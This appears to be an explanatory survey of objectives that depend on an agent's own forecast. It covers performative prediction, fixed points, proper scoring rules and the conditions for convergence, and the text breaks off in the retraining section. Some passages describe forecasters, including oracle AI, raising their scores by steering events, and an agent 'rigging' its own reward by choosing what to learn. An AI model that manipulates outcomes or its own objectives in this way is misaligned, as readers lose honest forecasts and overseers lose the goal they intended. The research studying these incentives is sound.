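# Objectives that refer to the agent's own forecasts: fixed points, stability and incentives to manipulate

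## What does it mean for an objective to refer to the agent's own forecast?

An objective refers to an agent's own forecast when the agent's success depends on what it predicts or expects as well as on what happens. A weather forecaster who earns a bonus for accuracy has such an objective. So does a taxi driver who counts a day as a failure if it brings in less than he expected. The agent can treat the right forecast as a fact to discover as long as its forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Otherwise, which forecast is right depends on which one the agent makes. Statisticians, economists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers work on versions of this problem.

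A bank run makes a convenient example, which comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers see the number and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the number itself changes the chance of a run. Suppose that after forecast p the true chance is

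f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the three brackets multiply to 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.036, and the chance of a run is 0.3 − 0.054, or 24.6%, so the forecast was too high. If it prints 70%, the chance is 71.8%, so the forecast was slightly too low. But at p = 0.1 the first bracket is zero, so the correction is zero and f(0.1) = 0.1, which means the chance of a run equals the printed forecast. This also happens at 0.6 and 0.9, where the other brackets are zero, and nowhere else. The newspaper could therefore print any one of three different forecasts and be right, and further research into the bank would not help it choose between them.

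The *forecast* p is the probability that an agent reports or holds for an outcome. With more than two outcomes, p is a probability distribution over them. The *reaction map* f gives the true probability of the outcome, f(p), once the agent has made forecast p. A forecast with f(p) = p is a *fixed point*, or self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues define f(p) as what the forecaster itself believes after making forecast p, but the two definitions agree for a forecaster who understands its readers. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader who sees p learns little about the actual risk if f(p) can be far from p.

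### Paying for accuracy

The usual way to pay for forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*. Write S(p, q) for the expected payment to a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the rule as proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is q has no reason to report anything else.

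Two rules do most of the work in practice. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. The logarithmic rule pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. A line of algebra for each shows why honesty pays:

- Quadratic: S(p, q) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is largest at p = q.
- Logarithmic: the slope of S(p, q) in p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive below q and negative above it, so the peak is again at p = q.

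Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes 30% expects 0.79 for saying so and 0.75 for saying 50%.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the quadratic rule to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. (They write scores as penalties to minimise, which changes only the sign.) The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the quadratic rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. The negative of the logarithmic score is also the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

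Both lines of algebra treat q as a constant. Once the forecast has an effect, q becomes f(p), and the expected quadratic payment becomes

1 − f(p)(1 − f(p)) − (p − f(p))².

The last term still penalises inaccuracy. The middle term measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the event is certain either way. The forecaster previously had no control over this term, but it now changes with the report, so a forecaster can gain by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate. In the bank-run case, the highest-scoring report is 100%, although the true chance is then only 94.6%.

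### Four ways for an objective to depend on a forecast

The newspaper's forecaster stands for agents that are scored on accuracy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning the term "performative prediction" for cases where a forecast or model changes the distribution it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to utterances such as "I apologize" that do something rather than describe something.

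Their survey includes many everyday examples. A lender that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that announces the fastest route can send so many drivers there that the route becomes congested. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can spend money on those pupils and prevent the predicted outcome. A higher forecast can therefore raise or lower the true probability of the outcome.

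An agent may also be unsure what it ought to want, and weight its possible goals by its own probabilities. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn their reward function (the rule that assigns a value to each course of events) while already acting on it. The running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends and who asks only one parent. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child gives probability w to the banker's function being right, it expects a reward of 10w + (1 − w).

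Suppose the child already knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother sets w to 1 and earns a reward of 10, while asking the father sets w to 0 and earns a reward of 1. A child who maximises expected reward asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, and it has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask. *Rigging* means acting to shift one's own probabilities about the goal towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. If the child knew only that its parents agreed, but not on what, it would learn something from either parent's answer and would have no way to rig the outcome.

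The best-known case in economics is an agent whose expectation is its target. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that people experience outcomes as gains or losses relative to what they recently expected, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A taxi driver who generally makes $200 a day will have a target of about $200. The model requires a person's expectation to be realistic, but what she does also depends on what she expects.

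In Kőszegi and Rabin's shopping example, what a shopper expects to do can determine what she does. Suppose she values a pair of shoes at $1 and the price is $1.20. Gains relative to her expectations count as much as consumption itself, and losses count double. If she expected to buy, buying gives her −0.20, while walking away gives her a gain of 1.20 in money and a loss of 2 for the missing shoes, or −0.80 in total, so she buys. If she expected not to buy, walking away gives her 0, while buying gives her −0.20 from consumption, a gain of 1 for the shoes and a loss of 2.40 for the money, or −1.60 in total, so she doesn't buy. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan that she would carry out if she expected to a personal equilibrium, and at this price both buying and not buying are personal equilibria.

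Finally, an agent's forecast of its own act may help determine that act. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) discusses a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death goes to the city named in an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if he is there. The book was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions of where he would be.

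If the man finds himself leaning towards Aleppo, his leaning is evidence that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look safer. If he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo starts to look safer. Each confident forecast of his own choice gives him a reason to choose the other city. This stops only when he gives each city a probability of one half, so that neither looks better. Armendt argues that under plausible assumptions his deliberation will eventually settle there. The forecast changes the man's own view of what to do, without any newspaper reader having to react to it.

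### Optimising through the forecast, or holding its effect fixed

An agent in any of these positions can work out its best move in two ways, and much of what follows depends on which it uses.

*Optimising through the forecast* means choosing a forecast or action while taking into account its effect on the outcome and on one's own probabilities. A scored forecaster does this by searching for the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). Perdomo and colleagues call the solutions *performatively optimal*.

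*Holding the forecast's effect fixed* means taking the current probability q as given and choosing the p that maximises S(p, q). The choice is self-consistent only if q is still the true probability after the agent has chosen p. This means p* must maximise S(p, f(p*)) over p, with f(p*) held fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call such solutions *performatively stable*. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it brings about cannot refute its optimality. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the p that maximises S(p, q) is q itself, so for probability forecasts the stable solutions are exactly the fixed points of f.

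A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between holding the forecast's effect fixed and optimising through it. One make of coin is biased towards heads and the other towards tails. The forecaster announces a chance of heads of 1/2 + θ for the first make and 1/2 − θ for the second, choosing θ to minimise expected squared error. The true chances are 1/2 + (μ + εθ) and 1/2 − (μ + εθ), where μ is the coin's built-in bias and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the chances in its own direction. Holding the effect fixed leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε), while optimising through the forecast leads to θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

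When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads for the heads-biased coin, and the true chance is then 75%. The optimising forecaster announces 83.3%, which makes the true chance 76.7%. Its forecast is almost seven percentage points too high, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration biases the coin further towards heads, making the outcome easier to predict.

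Researchers disagree about which solution to prefer because they want forecasts for different purposes. If the aim is a low loss, the optimum is best by definition. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) compares stable models to people in an online echo chamber, who hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas hold up elsewhere, and focuses on the optimum for that reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues also regard the optimum as typically more desirable, though harder to find and verify. Anyone can test a model for stability by retraining it on the data it produces, but testing for optimality requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each of those would produce. Oesterheld and colleagues take the perspective of the forecast's reader and reach the opposite preference. They consider proposals for *oracle AI*, a system that only makes predictions and does not pursue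 goals in the world. If such a system improves its score by influencing events, that is a defect. In the coin example, the person who relies on the forecast would surely prefer the 75%.

The same distinction applies to the other cases. The child who asks its mother is optimising through its own probabilities. If it held w fixed, both parents would offer the same expected reward, 10w + (1 − w), and it would have no reason to prefer either. Kőszegi and Rabin build the fixed version into their definition, since their shopper takes her earlier expectation as given when she reaches the till. As a result, when prices are uncertain, she often would not carry out the plan that would be best for her in advance. The man in Damascus follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. At each moment he holds fixed his current belief about what the book contains, because nothing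 he does now can alter its contents, even though his next thought may change that belief.

For a machine-learning system, the difference can depend on how its developers compute the training signal. Suppose they draw an outcome from f(p) and then adjust the forecast in the direction that would have scored better on that outcome. The adjustment treats the outcome as given, so on average it holds the forecast's effect fixed. Developers can impose this explicitly with a *stop-gradient*, which blocks the learning signal from passing through the forecast's effect on the world. If they instead try many forecasts and reinforce whichever scores best, they are selecting for S(p, f(p)), and the system learns to optimise through the forecast even though no one told it to.

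### The questions that follow

The bank-run map has fixed points, but some reaction maps have none. A continuous map always has at least one, so fixed points can be missing only if the reaction jumps. The instruction "be accurate" fully determines the forecast only when there is a single fixed point. If there are three, the newspaper can be accurate by publishing a forecast that helps to calm the bank's customers or one that helps to frighten them.

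Some fixed points are also easier to reach than others. If a newspaper prints 50%, it finds that the true chance is 47.6%. If it then prints 47.6%, it finds that the true chance is 44.6%. Its forecast is moving away from the fixed point at 60% and towards the one at 10%. A fixed point is *attracting* if repeated correction moves the forecast towards it, and *repelling* if it moves the forecast away.

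The remaining questions are about incentives: what an agent gains by steering towards one forecast over another, whether that forecast is a fixed point, and whether a different payment or training method would remove the gain.

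## Does a forecast that stays true after it is announced always exist?

Economists argued about this question long before the term "performative prediction" existed. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, published a book on economic forecasting in 1928 and thought the answer was no. According to Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, he doubted that economies were regular enough for the forecasting methods of the time. He also argued that, however good the theory behind it, a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

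Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will look for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work this out too, which makes Dover look safe again, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more people. Hendry and Morgan (1995), in *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*, reprint a 1929 review whose author admired Morgenstern's courage in challenging the institutes then spending heavily on business forecasts.

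Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon argued the same in a paper on election polls that year.

Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody forecasts one, and announcing a forecast p keeps enough drivers away to cut the chance to f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If the forecaster announces 90%, the true chance falls to 18%. If she corrects the forecast to 18%, some drivers come back and the chance rises to 75.6%. These are the reactions and counter-reactions that worried Morgenstern. But if she announces 50%, the chance is 50%. A forecaster who knows f can find this number by solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p, without following the chain of reactions.

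The general argument for a single probability uses the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast.

- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0 because f(0) is a probability.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no probability exceeds 1.
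- If f is continuous, so is g, and therefore g(p*) = 0 for some p* between 0 and 1. At that point f(p*) = p*.

The proof works whether people's reactions tend to fulfil the forecast or defeat it.

### Knowing the reaction

A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps to herself, and concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in the private kind. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their public forecaster needs to know the whole reaction map, including how much people will believe her.

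In the traffic example, suppose only half the drivers listen to the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. The forecast that stays true once announced is now about 64%. A forecaster who assumes that everyone listens will still announce 50%, and the true chance will be 70%. Her private prediction of 90% is right whether all or half of the drivers listen, so she cannot work out what to announce from it alone.

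Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. Some people in the model are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even if she doesn't know how widely people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast. A fully believed public forecast can then come true even if no correct private forecast was available.

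In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### What Brouwer's theorem requires

Forecasts often have more than one component, such as the probabilities of several election results or the prices of several goods. Grunberg and Modigliani and Simon therefore used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result above to any finite number of dimensions. It applies to a continuous map that takes a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set into itself, and it guarantees at least one fixed point. Each condition rules out a particular kind of failure:

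- A closed set includes its own boundary. Suppose a forecaster may never claim certainty, and the true probability is always (1 + p)/2, halfway between her forecast and 1. The only fixed point is 1, which she may not announce.
- A bounded set does not stretch to infinity. If the market price always ends up a dollar above the forecast price, no forecast is correct.
- A convex set contains every average of its members. If a forecaster may only say "yes" or "no", and her reader always does the opposite, both answers are wrong.
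- A continuous map has no jumps, so a small change in the forecast cannot cause a sudden change in the outcome.

Probability forecasts always satisfy the conditions on the set, so only the continuity condition can fail. With three possible outcomes, for example, the forecasts form a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one outcome. The triangle includes its edges, has a finite size and contains every average of its points.

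Convexity became a point of dispute. The cosmologist John Barrow, who criticised Simon's proof in his book *Impossibility*, wrote in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The forum post *Fixed points and free will* gives the underlying mathematics. If a forecaster must tell someone which action they will take, and they have at least two options, they can always choose a different action from the one announced.

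Barrow is right about forecasts that must name one choice, but a forecaster can instead announce a probability, which can vary continuously even when the choices are discrete. When the forecast is of a vote share, this discreteness matters little in a large electorate. If each of a million voters changes sides at a different forecast value, the vote share moves by one millionth at a time, and some forecast will be accurate to within a single vote. The serious failures arise when the outcome jumps at some forecast value because many people, or one powerful person, react at that value.

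### A threshold that leaves no correct forecast

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example in which no forecast stays true after it is announced. An event, such as a wave of Covid-19 infections, has a probability of 0.8 if the authorities do nothing and 0.25 if they intervene, for example with a lockdown. They intervene if the forecast exceeds 0.5.

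If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the authorities do nothing and the true probability is 0.8. If it is higher than 0.5, they impose a lockdown and the true probability is 0.25. No forecast stays true after it is announced, because announcing 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.25, and announcing 0.25 leaves it at 0.8. The forecaster's error is at least 0.3 if she announces 0.5 or lower, and more than 0.25 if she announces anything higher.

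Whether a correct forecast exists can depend on the direction of the jump. If a forecast above 0.5 instead frightens people and raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.8, both 0.25 and 0.8 are correct forecasts, despite the jump. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the Knaster–Tarski theorem requires monotonicity instead of continuity. For a single probability, the theorem implies that a reaction map has a fixed point if a higher forecast never lowers the true probability.

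Let f(p) be the probability of the event after forecast p is announced. If f never decreases, at least one forecast stays true after it is announced. To prove this, let s be the smallest number that is at least as large as every forecast p with f(p) ≥ p. For each such p, p ≤ f(p) ≤ f(s), because f never decreases, so s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), so f(s) is also one of these forecasts. It therefore cannot exceed s, and f(s) = s. A jump in f can eliminate every correct forecast only if a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as a successful warning does.

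### Smoothing the reaction, or randomising it

Suppose the authorities become gradually more willing to intervene. Their probability of intervening rises in a straight line from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at a forecast of 0.55. Between those values,

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.55 × (p − 0.45)/0.1.

Solving f(p) = p gives a forecast of about 0.504, at which the authorities intervene with about 54% probability. Several regional authorities with slightly different thresholds would have a similar effect on the national average. Any smoothing that removes the jump restores a correct forecast, however steep the reaction remains.

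The authorities could also keep their threshold and randomise only when the forecast is exactly 0.5. If they then intervene with probability 6/11, the event's probability is 0.8 − 0.55 × 6/11 = 0.5, and the forecast is correct.

Kakutani's theorem generalises this solution by replacing the reaction map with a rule that assigns a set F(p) of possible reactions to each forecast p. The forecasts must again form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set. Each F(p) must be non-empty and convex, and the graph of F must be closed, which means that any limit of possible forecast–reaction pairs is also a possible pair. Under these conditions, some forecast p belongs to F(p).

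In the lockdown example, F(p) contains only 0.8 when p is below the threshold and only 0.25 when p is above it. At the threshold, it contains every value between them, because the authorities can produce any of these by choosing how often to intervene. These values form a vertical segment that closes the gap in the graph and includes 0.5.

The theorem doesn't explain why the authorities should choose 6/11. If they are indifferent at the threshold, they have no reason to reject 6/11 or to prefer it. The same holds for Holmes and Moriarty if each cares only about whether they end up at the same station. When both choose each station with probability one half, neither can do better by changing, and a public forecast of those probabilities is correct. Friedman notes that Morgenstern returned to this example in his book on game theory with John von Neumann. Reflective oracles, idealised devices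 that answer questions about programs that may consult them, also randomise where a definite answer would be contradictory.

### Letting the forecaster randomise

Even if the forecaster has no influence over how the authorities decide, she can randomise her own forecast, provided she accepts a weaker standard of correctness. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she predicts. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, show that known methods for achieving calibration share the idea of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. Deterministic methods find such forecasts with a fixed-point argument, while randomised methods use a minimax argument, which game theorists use to find the best random strategy against an opponent.

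In the lockdown example, the forecaster could choose at random each day, announcing 50% with probability 5/11 and 50.1% with probability 6/11. The event would then happen 80% of the time after the lower forecast and 25% of the time after the higher one, or 50% of the time overall. The forecasts would look almost perfectly accurate if the two were grouped together, even though each is badly wrong when checked separately.

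How strict a standard this is depends on which groupings, or tests, the forecaster has to pass. Juan Perdomo makes this precise in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and let y be the outcome after she announces p. A test c assigns a weight c(x, p) to each combination of case and forecast. A predictor is *performatively multicalibrated* with error ε if

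|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in a chosen collection. The average runs over cases, over the predictor's own random choices and over the outcomes that its forecasts help to bring about.

The simplest test gives every forecast a weight of 1, so it checks only that the average forecast equals the average outcome. For a single fixed forecast, this is the condition used by Grunberg and Modigliani, and by Simon. For a randomising forecaster, the test is very weak. In the lockdown example, the forecaster could announce 100% on 51.6% of days and 0% on the rest. The event would happen on 51.6% of days, so she would pass, although neither forecast is close to the true probability. She would fail if the test c = p were added, because its average is about −0.39, far from 0.

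Perdomo proves that a forecaster can achieve multicalibration for rich collections of tests however the outcome depends on the forecast, provided outcomes lie in a bounded range. He reduces the problem to a seemingly harder game in which, each round, a learner commits to a forecast and an opponent picks the outcome after seeing it. Existing algorithms keep the learner's accumulated error small on every test whatever the opponent does, so their guarantee also covers outcomes that react to the forecast.

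One of these algorithms, K29, shows where the need for continuity has gone. Leaving out the features x, suppose the learner has already made forecasts pᵢ and seen outcomes yᵢ, with yᵢ = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each possible new forecast p, the algorithm computes

S(p) = Σ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the function k, called a kernel, determines how much weight each past error gets. If k gives more weight to forecasts close to p, a positive S(p) means that forecasts similar to p have been too low so far. The learner then follows three rules:

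- If S(1) ≥ 0, announce 1.
- If S(0) ≤ 0, announce 0.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find a p between them with S(p) = 0, by repeatedly halving the interval.

This argument again uses the intermediate value theorem, but here S must be continuous. The learner can ensure this by choosing a continuous k. She never has to evaluate f, so f may jump anywhere.

The rules ensure that (y − p)S(p) ≤ 0 for every outcome y. Geometrically, each new error is at a right angle to the accumulated error or points partly against it. If each error has a length of at most 1, the squared length of the total therefore grows by at most 1 per round. After n rounds, the total error is at most √n and the average error is at most 1/√n.

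To turn the game into a predictor, Perdomo runs it for n rounds in the real world and saves the prediction rule from each round. For every new case, the final predictor picks one of the saved rules at random. With K29 and a finite collection of |C| tests, its error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(|C|/n) + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n).

For ten tests and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 observations and 0.012 after a million. No method can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate, since even the error in estimating an ordinary coin's bias shrinks no faster than that.

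Perdomo also shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that passes suitable tests is approximately performatively stable. Most earlier methods for finding stable predictors required the reaction to a forecast to be smooth, but many real institutions do not react smoothly. School counsellors, for example, often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. A forecaster who randomises can reach a stable mixture of forecasts even where no single forecast would be stable.

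This result is consistent with the lockdown example because the K29 guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in p. The test "1 if the forecast exceeds 50%, otherwise 0" is discontinuous, and the mixture of 50% and 50.1% fails it by about 0.14. The authorities use this test to decide whether to intervene, so the mixture serves them worst of all readers. Whenever they see 50.1% and intervene, the true probability is 25%.

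### Calibrated forecasts of an unpredictable world

Even a predictor that passes every continuous test can perform badly. Perdomo's example has no features and the following reaction map:

- f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5
- f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

Every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point once announced, so there is no fixed point. If the forecaster instead chooses 0.5 or 0.5 + α with equal probability, where α is tiny, the event's probability is 0.51 after the lower forecast and 0.49 + α after the higher one. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both 0.5 + α/2. On any test c that depends continuously on the forecast, her error is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)), which shrinks to zero as α does.

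Her expected squared error, however, is about 0.25, the variance of an event with a 50% chance, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always announces p has an expected squared error of f(p)(1 − f(p)) + 0.0001. Always announcing 0 makes the event's probability 0.01 and gives an error of 0.01. Always announcing 1 gives the same error. The error is largest at p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, where the event's probability is exactly 0.5 and the error is 0.2501. The calibrated forecaster's error is therefore almost as large as any forecaster's can be in this world.

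The same problem can occur even without a jump, when reactions are smooth. In the bank-run example, a newspaper would be perfectly calibrated if it printed 10%, 60% or 90%, but its expected squared error would be 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.24 at 60%.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as describe them, but his example supports a narrower conclusion. The forecaster who announces 0 is no more truthful than the one who announces 50%, since both are wrong by one percentage point. Her squared error is lower only because her forecast makes the event almost impossible. That is an improvement only if people don't want the event to happen, which squared error does not measure. Neither calibration nor a low error is enough to justify choosing one outcome over another.

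### Forecasts that depend on the response

A forecaster who doesn't want to randomise can instead forecast the outcome under each possible response. In the lockdown example, she could announce that the probability is 80% if the authorities do nothing and 25% if they intervene. Both statements remain true whatever the authorities decide. Forecasts of global temperature under different emissions scenarios, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, have the same form.

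Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this solution succeeds. Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome and A the variable on which the forecast is conditional, here the authorities' decision. The key condition is that A separates F from Y in the causal diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through A and no hidden factor influences both A and Y. Under this condition, the forecast doesn't change the probability of Y given A, so the true conditional probabilities are fixed in advance and the forecaster can report them.

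Boeken and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary for the causal diagram alone to guarantee a correct conditional forecast. Such a forecast exists in every world that fits the diagram if and only if A separates F from Y. Without separation, some of those worlds may still allow a correct forecast, as the bank-run example does even without conditioning.

Separation can fail because the forecast can affect the outcome in a second way. A frightening forecast may lead people to stay at home even without a lockdown. The forecaster would then also have to condition on people's voluntary behaviour.

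A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose the authorities also read confidential hospital reports, and intervene if either the forecast or the reports look alarming. If they intervene after a low forecast, the reports must have been alarming, so the wave is probably serious. But if they intervene after a high forecast, the reports may have been reassuring. The probability of a wave given intervention therefore depends on the forecast again, because conditioning on A links F and Y through the reports.

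Even when separation holds, a conditional forecast leaves out how likely each response is. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs the overall probability of a wave, which is 0.8 × (1 − π) + 0.25 × π, where π is the probability of intervention. If the forecaster also publishes that number, and the authorities apply their 50% threshold to it, the original problem returns. She can sometimes avoid it by forecasting only the period before any new policy could take effect.

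Part of a conditional forecast also goes untested, because if the authorities intervene, nobody observes what would have happened without intervention. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish *observational correctness*, which concerns responses that can occur after the forecast, from *counterfactual correctness*, which concerns those that cannot. A forecaster could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, prompt a lockdown and never face contrary evidence. Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, she may not report it, since ordinary proper scoring rules can reward an incorrect one.

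Finally, conditioning is useful only if something remains to be predicted once the response is known. In the lockdown example, the virus still determines how many people fall ill. In a bank run, the forecast influences whether depositors withdraw their money, and those withdrawals are the run. The newspaper could confidently predict a run if most depositors withdraw, but its readers would learn nothing about the bank.

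## How many fixed points are there, and which can be reached?

A continuous reaction map has at least one fixed point. Whether it has more, and which ones a forecaster can reach by correcting her errors, depends mostly on the map's slope. The slope measures how much the true probability changes when the forecast changes slightly. The traffic map f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p has a slope of −0.8, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points lowers the probability of a jam by eight points.

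Suppose the slope is never larger in size than some number c below 1, so that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ c|p − q| for any two forecasts. Banach's fixed-point theorem then says that there is exactly one fixed point p*, and that repeated correction converges to it from any starting forecast. Existence follows from continuity, and the rest takes two steps:

- If p* and q* were both fixed points, the distance between them would equal |f(p*) − f(q*)|, which is at most c|p* − q*|. Only a distance of zero can be that small, so p* and q* are the same.
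- Each correction replaces p with f(p). Since |f(p) − p*| = |f(p) − f(p*)| ≤ c|p − p*|, each correction multiplies the error by c or less.

The reactions and counter-reactions that worried Morgenstern therefore die out in the traffic example. The forecasts are 90%, 18%, 75.6%, 29.5% and so on. Each is on the opposite side of 50% from the previous one and four-fifths as far away. After ten corrections the forecast is 54.3%.

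Convergence depends on the absolute value of the slope, but there can be several fixed points only if the slope reaches +1 somewhere, meaning that raising the forecast there raises the true probability by at least as much. If the slope stays below 1, f(p) − p falls throughout and can cross zero only once. A continuous map then has a single fixed point, however strongly people react against the forecast.

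### The three fixed points of the bank run

The bank-run map has a slope of 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Near 10%, each correction leaves about 40% of the previous error. Near 60%, a forecast that is one percentage point off moves to about 1.2 points off. The fixed points at 10% and 90% are attracting, and the one at 60% is repelling. Two newspapers that start on either side of 60% and print the latest true chance each time end up far apart:

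| Corrections made | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

Attracting and repelling fixed points alternate like this in any smooth map that never decreases. If the map starts above the line f(p) = p at p = 0 and ends below it at p = 1, it must cross the line downwards, and any later upward crossing must be followed by another downward one. Unless the map touches the line somewhere without crossing it, the number of fixed points is therefore odd, and every upward crossing is a repelling fixed point.

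### Corrections that overshoot

A single fixed point can also be repelling, if the slope is below −1. Suppose a city forecasts whether a beach will be overcrowded. The chance of overcrowding is 95% if the forecast is below 20% and 5% if it is above 80%, and falls linearly in between, with a slope of −1.5. The only fixed point is 50%. If the city starts at 52%, its corrected forecasts are 47%, 54.5%, 43.3% and 60.1%, and they soon settle into alternating between 95% and 5%.

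The city can fix this by moving only part of the way from p to f(p). If it replaces p with (1 − λ)p + λf(p), where λ is the step size, the fixed points stay the same, but a slope of s becomes 1 − λ(1 − s). With s = −1.5 and λ = 0.2, the new slope is 0.5. Starting at 95%, the city now announces 77%, 63.5% and 56.8%, and the error keeps halving.

Taking smaller steps does not make the 60% forecast in the bank run stable. With step size λ, its slope of 1.225 becomes 1 + 0.225λ, which is above 1 for every positive λ, so a forecaster who simply responds to her errors will move away from 60%. The newspaper can still find this fixed point by deliberately searching for it. The true chance is below the forecast at 50% and above it at 70%, so a fixed point lies between them. If the newspaper repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half where the difference between the true chance and the forecast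 changes sign, ten tests narrow the range to 0.02 percentage points.

### Retraining a model

A machine-learning model usually has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and using it can change more than the outcome it predicts. A credit model may change who applies for loans and what they report, as well as who defaults. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace the reaction map with a *distribution map* D. If θ is the list of the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. This distribution depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

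Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. *Repeated retraining* chooses each new model θₜ₊₁ to minimise the expected loss on data from D(θₜ), the distribution that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is tested on data from the distribution it produces.

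When the forecast is a single probability scored by squared error, retraining is the same as correcting the forecast, because the best forecast for an event with probability f(p) is f(p).

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance r, the distribution moves by at most εr. Here the distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the data points must travel to turn one into the other.
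- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss, its slope in each parameter, changes when the data or the parameters change. A small β means a gentle change.
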